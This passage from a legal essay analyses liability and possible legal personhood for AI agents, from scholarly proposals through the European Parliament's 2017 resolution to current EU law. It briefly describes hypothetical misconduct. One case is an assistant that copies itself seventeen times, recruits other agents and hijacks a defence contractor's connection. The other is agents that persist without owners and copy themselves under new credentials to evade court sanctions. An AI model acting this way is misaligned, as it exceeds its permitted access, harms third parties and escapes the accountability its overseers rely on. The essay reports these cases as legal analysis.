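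Karnow's registry would pay for some harm that strict liability misses, without making anything a legal person. But Koops and colleagues wondered how anyone would identify the registered agent if it were spread over a network with shifting boundaries, and they saw the same difficulty with personhood. A victim who cannot find the liable agent gains nothing from its liability, and may be worse off if its principal is no longer liable.

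### How Hildebrandt's position changed

In 2010, Koops and colleagues proposed dealing with artificial agents in stages. In the short term, courts would stretch existing law, for example by treating a user's general intention as enough for each contract. Legislatures could add special rules for electronic agents. Anyone worried about what an agent might do could already get the cap on losses that a "Ltd. Agent" would provide by setting up a company to act as the agent's principal.

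The middle term would begin if businesses or consumers found unpredictable agents too risky. Legislatures could then introduce strict liability and a public register, possibly with limited legal personhood. The agent would pay damages from its commissions and insurance, but would not be criminally liable. Full personhood would be a matter for the long term.

Koops and colleagues were cautious about the middle stage. They thought existing law worked well enough for the agents of the time, and that limited personhood was something "we may have to consider" later. They also reported a more enthusiastic majority view in the literature, that limited personhood with strict liability would sooner or later be a good solution to the accountability gap, particularly for contracts. The majority view comes at the end of the article, so it is easy to mistake for their own conclusion.

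By 2020, Hildebrandt questioned more sharply what personhood would add. Her textbook presents stricter liability as a development of current law, but puts a question mark after "future law" when it discusses registering agents as persons. She also stresses the warning that developers and users might outsource their responsibility and take more risks.

Her view of innovation had shifted too. The 2010 article warned that treating agents as tools could expose users to so much risk that they would avoid useful technology. In 2020, discussing an expert group that had advised the European Commission against personhood, she suggested that holding the risk-takers liable could stimulate innovation by making agents more reliable. Both effects are possible. Unlimited liability may deter a small business, but customers may also avoid agents if neither the makers nor the users are liable for harm. Affordable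 insurance would help with both problems.

### Pagallo's middle course

The Turin law professor Pagallo (2018), in *Vital, Sophia, and Co*, thinks that much of this debate confuses legal personhood with legal agenthood, the ability to act with legal effect in business. He criticises Hildebrandt's earlier claim that a computer agent would need personhood to qualify as a legal agent. Slaves in ancient Rome could do business for their masters without being legal persons, and the European Union existed for almost two decades without legal personality of its own.

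Pagallo therefore recommends that legislators set aside full personhood for now and look at new forms of accountability in contract and business law. His examples are registers, insurance and a modern version of the *peculium*, the fund a Roman slave could trade with. He also wants governments to test such rules before adopting them widely. Japan has set up special zones for trying out robots, including one in Tsukuba in 2011.

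Some of the disagreement with Hildebrandt is over what "legal person" means. Pagallo mostly has in mind "proper legal 'persons' with their constitutional rights", whereas she allows for a legal person that can only make contracts and pay damages. Her claim is also true of current law in most jurisdictions, and on her own theory a legislature could change that. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes a recent proposal along these lines, under which AI agents would be "legal actors" with their own duties but not legal persons.

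Legal personhood could still change who owns the fund. A *peculium* belonged to the master, and Ruth would similarly own whatever money she set aside for her shopping agent. If the agent were a legal person, it could own the money itself, and Ruth's other creditors might be unable to touch it, which could help people the agent harmed. But a legislature could also reserve the fund for them by statute, as it can with insurance money, so Pagallo's solution seems to provide most of the benefit with less risk of creating a liability shield.

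Pagallo also responds to Bryson, Diamantis and Grant. He accepts that people might use robots to shield themselves from responsibility, but notes that responsibility can also disappear without new legal persons, when harm results from the accumulated actions of many people and computers. He thinks experiments are needed to find out how well registers and funds would deal with either danger.

### Agents with no owner, and agents nobody can count

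All these alternatives to personhood assume that a victim can find somebody responsible for the agent. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, expect that this will often be impossible. They imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner's death, and then harms someone. Making owners strictly liable would not help the victim if the system has no owner.

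They borrow a solution from maritime law, which lets a court arrest and sell a ship whose owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court could similarly seize an AI agent's operating capital or "arrest" its software. For agents that do have owners, they suggest a "digital peculium" of registered capital or insurance.

However, a ship is valuable and hard to hide, and there is only one of it. Leibo and colleagues recognise that an agent could copy itself and obtain new credentials after a court punished it, much as a dishonest trader closes one company and opens another. They would therefore require lasting identities and perhaps a deposit that the agent loses if it breaks the rules.

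*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes to prevent agents from becoming ownerless. Its registry would refuse any agent without a clear owner. An agent that lost contact with its principal would lose its authority when its credentials expired or it missed a check-in, and every participating system would then turn it away. The proposal leaves open whether the law should ever recognise such an agent as a person. The scheme could not stop an agent that stayed outside the participating systems, but personhood might not help with that agent either, since it would probably have no registered fund for a victim to claim from.

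Even when there are many owners, it may be unclear whose agent did the damage. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a case in 2030 in which an AI assistant offers to speed up a slow home internet connection and the user taps "Yes". The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and calls in agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which one made the decision.

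Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a legal person that human beings own and AI systems run. It could own property, including the computing power its AI systems need, and people could sue it. Each of its legal acts would carry a digital certificate traceable to its owners. Arbel and colleagues also expect the AI systems in charge to avoid causing harm, because paying damages would reduce the resources they need for their own goals. The systems would not have to be conscious to respond in this way. This differs from the usual answer to Hildebrandt's first question, because personhood would influence the agent as well as provide a defendant.

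The certificate works best for contracts, where the other side can insist on seeing it. An agent that breaks into a network would not need to show one. Arbel and colleagues do not think voluntary adoption would be enough, and they consider making A-corps compulsory. They also say owners could be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. If an A-corp with 100,000 euros caused 300,000 euros of damage that its owners could not reasonably have prevented, the victim would apparently still be 200,000 euros short.

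## The European Parliament's proposal for electronic persons

In a resolution of 16 February 2017, the European Parliament (2017) asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose a directive on civil law rules for robotics. It listed six options on liability for the Commission to study. The last was to give robots a specific legal status "in the long run", so that at least the most advanced autonomous robots could become "electronic persons" and would have to pay for any damage they caused. Parliament added that this status might also apply where robots made autonomous decisions or dealt with third parties independently.

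The vote was a request to the Commission and did not make any robot a legal person. EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) noted that the Commission could refuse the whole request but would have to give reasons.

### The other five options

The electronic person came at the end of a list that was mostly about insurance. Parliament also asked the Commission to consider:

- compulsory insurance for some kinds of robot, as for cars;
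- a compensation fund, which would pay for uninsured damage among other things;
- limited liability for makers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a fund or jointly took out insurance;
- whether to have one general fund or a separate fund for each category of robot;
- a public register linking each robot to its fund, where anyone dealing with the robot could look up the limits of its liability for property damage.

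These five options already include most of what Wettig and Zehendner wanted from their "Ltd. Agent": an entry in a register, a stated limit and some money. None of them requires the robot to be a person. The third would also limit what owners have to pay, the effect that critics of robot personhood fear most, so a legislature can create a liability shield without creating a new legal person.

Other parts of the resolution are hard to reconcile with the sixth option. Parliament held that "at least at the present stage" responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. It also thought that the more a robot could learn or act autonomously, and the longer its training, the more responsible its trainer should be. That principle would place the most liability on the trainers of the most sophisticated robots, whereas the sixth option would make those robots liable themselves. The annex sets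 out what the directive should contain, and its part on civil liability recommends compulsory insurance and a fund, but not electronic persons.

Some members evidently had doubts. The European Parliament's minutes, *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), show that the liberal ALDE group requested separate votes on the sixth option and on the words "at least at the present stage". Parliament kept both passages.

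### The version in Hildebrandt's textbook

Hildebrandt's textbook discusses this proposal in the introduction to its chapter on legal personhood, but her quotation differs from the adopted text. She cites point 31, which in the adopted text is about care robots for elderly people, instead of paragraph 59(f). Her quotation also lacks "in the long run" and gives electronic persons "specific rights and obligations", a phrase that is not in the adopted paragraph. Her wording and numbering match the draft report that Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg socialist in charge of the file, presented in May 2016. On 12 January 2017, Parliament's legal affairs committee adopted a softer compromise amendment that, as quoted in Genethique's *European Parliament*, already put the new status off to the longer term.

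Delvaux's draft offered robots rights as well as duties, while the adopted paragraph mentions only a duty to pay damages. A robot would still need some rights to perform that duty, since it would have to own the money it paid. But these are the kind of rights that let a company hold a bank account, and they are very different from rights to privacy or free expression.

Hildebrandt also gives the vote as 396 to 13, with 85 abstentions. The "thirteen" is probably a slip, since a European Parliament press release (2017) and EU Reporter both give 396 to 123, with the same number of abstentions. However, Parliament's online record of legislative business gives a different count of 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions (European Parliament, *Civil law rules on robotics*, 2017). The majority was large on any of these counts.

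### The open letter of 2018

Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter urging the Commission to drop the idea of electronic persons. Nevejans (2018) described the letter as modelled on one by Elon Musk. It had 257 signatories by 8 June 2018, according to *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), a RENFORCE Blog post by a legal scholar who decided to sign after attending a seminar on the subject in Utrecht. The signatories, who included experts in AI, robotics, ethics and law, called the electronic person "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" (quoted in Cuddy, *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*).

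The signatories objected partly because they thought Parliament had overestimated what robots could do. *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*, in The Irish Times, quotes them as saying that Parliament had only "a superficial understanding" of how unpredictable robots were and how they learned. Their low estimate of the technology no longer fits AI, since systems have become far more capable and often surprise their makers. But the signatories also denied that unpredictability makes it impossible to hold human beings liable. Strict liability supports them on this point, however capable robots become, because it doesn't require proof that anyone was at fault.

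The rest of their arguments were legal. Deleporte (2018), a French lawyer, notes that they rejected three models for the new status: the natural person, the legal entity (such as a company) and the trust. The signatories argued that if robots were natural persons, they would acquire human rights, which would conflict with the European Convention on Human Rights. UP' Magazine reported their argument that a robot could not be a person in the way a company is, because a company has natural persons who represent and direct it. A trust would similarly need a human trustee.

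A legislature could use Hildebrandt's theory to answer all three objections. She stresses that legal personhood is always more limited than the status of a human being, so a statute could let a robot hold insurance money and be sued without giving it a right to privacy. She agrees that legal persons need representatives, but a statute could require every registered robot to have one, just as company law requires directors. The signatories showed that an electronic person could not function without people, which is a good reason to ask what those people would owe, but they did not show that the status is impossible.

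Their more practical objection is stronger. As Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019) summarises it, neither the natural-person model nor the legal-entity model would solve the liability problem. Hildebrandt tests proposals in a similar way.

### The expert group's answer

The Commission set up an independent Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, which reported in 2019. The group concluded that giving devices or autonomous systems a legal personality was "not necessary", because the harm they cause can and should be attributed to existing persons or bodies. Hildebrandt reproduces the group's main recommendations.

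The group wanted strict liability for anyone operating a permitted technology that puts others at increased risk, such as AI-driven robots in public spaces. The delivery firm in the earlier example would therefore owe the full 300,000 euros, however careful it had been. If a company providing the technical framework had more control over the robot than the firm did, courts should consider this when deciding who was the main operator. This would matter if, for example, a supplier ran and updated the robot's software from its own servers.

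People using less risky technology would be liable only if they were at fault, for instance in choosing, monitoring or maintaining it. But they should not be less accountable for an autonomous system than for a human helper. For example, a warehouse that replaced a forklift driver with software would still have to pay any claim it would have had to pay if the driver had caused the harm.

Manufacturers would be liable for defects even when changes made after the sale caused them, as long as they still controlled the product. The group also recommended compulsory insurance where third parties faced increased risk and, under certain conditions, compensation for destroyed data.

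Several recommendations dealt with evidence. If a technology made it unreasonably hard for a victim to prove part of a claim, courts should make proof easier. Systems should keep logs where appropriate, and if an operator failed to record the data or refused reasonable access to it, courts should reverse the burden of proof. In the smart home whose heating scalded its resident, the valve and the software might each appear to work correctly when examined separately. A log could show which had raised the temperature. Without a log, the defendant would have to disprove the claim.

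### Hildebrandt's view of the two routes

Hildebrandt leaves the question of electronic personhood to legislatures and does not say that Parliament was wrong to raise it. The proposal also does not conflict with her caveat about blame and fundamental rights. The RENFORCE Blog quotes Parliament's definition of a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and implement them "independently of external control or influence". In Hildebrandt's terms, this describes at most an autonomic agent, because it does not mention self-consciousness. Such an agent could still be a legal person for the purpose of paying damages.

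Even so, she presents the expert group's route favourably, as one that might encourage innovation. She reads the group as mainly concerned with keeping those who make, operate, use or update unpredictable agents accountable, so that they would not deploy these agents hazardously. In the preceding chapter, she expects private law liability to take the lead in adapting the law to connected technology, together with data protection, competition law and consumer protection. This is a policy preference that would be open to revision if ordinary liability left many victims uncompensated.

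### Putting the three questions to the proposal

Electronic personhood was meant to address damage for which no one else could be held liable. Compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, both on Parliament's list, would do that more simply. Personhood would mostly add to contract law, by allowing a robot that "interacts with third parties independently" to be bound by its own agreements. The expert group's recommendations are about damage, so they do not settle the contractual part of the proposal.

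Yet Parliament's definition of a smart robot would have excluded the agents most likely to make unexpected contracts. The definition includes the robot's physical form, and the resolution specifies at least a minor physical support. Ruth's shopping agent, which bought the 2,000-euro camera, exists only as software, so it would probably not have qualified as an electronic person.

The proposal would not solve the problem of a robot whose fund is empty. Parliament insisted that, except for damage to property, the new law should not restrict the extent of damages merely because a non-human agent had caused the harm. This protects the size of an injured pedestrian's claim but does not ensure that the robot has money to pay it. The victim would also still have to show which robot caused the harm.

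The first new problem is deciding which robots qualify. If only "the most sophisticated" robots could be persons, a manufacturer that wanted to shift liability would have a reason to describe its product as sophisticated. The RENFORCE Blog's post asks how anyone could tell that a computer is taking decisions at all, since even the Game of Life, a simulation with a handful of fixed rules, might be said to do so. At the Utrecht seminar, the EU lawyer Sybe de Vries questioned whether the EU had the power to create such persons. It can harmonise national laws where the internal market requires it, but a new civil law status for robots would be hard to introduce on that basis.

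On this analysis, the 2017 proposal fails Hildebrandt's test as a solution for accidents, and it was too undeveloped to judge as an idea for contracts.

### What the EU did instead

Parliament itself dropped the idea in a resolution of 20 October 2020 on civil liability for AI. It said that AI systems did not need legal personality, since someone had nearly always built, deployed or interfered with the system that caused the harm. It asked the Commission for a regulation that would make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and require them to take out insurance. The regulation would have capped compensation at two million euros for death or injury and one million for damage to property. Operators of other systems would have been liable unless they could prove they were not at fault.

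In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive instead of that regulation. Victims would still have had to prove fault, but the directive would have made this easier. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Once a victim had shown fault, courts could often have presumed that it had led to the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

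The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is mainly meant to prevent harm. Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible. Deployers, the organisations that use them, have to follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. A company that breaks the rules can be fined, but the Act gives an injured person no claim for damages.

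The new Product Liability Directive, also adopted in 2024, is the main route to compensation. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. The table compares EU law with what the expert group wanted.

| Expert group's recommendation (2019) | EU law |
|---|---|
| Strict liability for operators of risky technology | No general rule for AI; national law decides |
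| Manufacturers liable for defects arising after sale under their control | Yes, including defects from software updates |
| Compulsory insurance where others face increased risk | No general rule for AI |
| Easier proof for victims | Yes, in claims for defective products |
| Logs, with the burden of proof reversed if they are missing | Logs for high-risk systems; courts presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered |
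| Compensation for destroyed data | Yes, unless the data are used for professional purposes |
| No legal personality for AI systems | None granted |

The resident scalded by her smart home would gain most from the new directive. In deciding whether the heating was defective, a court must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after the sale, so the manufacturer cannot simply blame a routine that the system learned. If technical complexity made proof excessively difficult, she would need to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, was likely. The manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states may restrict this defence. Where it remains available, it preserves a small part of the accountability gap, because the victim bears the loss from a danger that nobody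 could have known about.

The pedestrian hit by the delivery robot is less well protected. If the robot was defective, she can claim against its manufacturer. If it worked as well as anyone was entitled to expect and still hit her, she has to claim against the delivery firm under national law, which in many cases will mean proving fault. Strict liability for operators would have closed this gap.

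The directive does not help Ruth, because it provides compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for an unwanted camera. National contract law still determines whether she has to pay for it.

The directive also does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a hobbyist releases an agent for free and an unknown user runs it, the victim may have no manufacturer to claim against and be unable to find the operator. The directive allows member states to compensate such victims through national schemes, but does not oblige them to. These schemes are similar to the fund Parliament suggested in 2017, and would work without making the agent a person.
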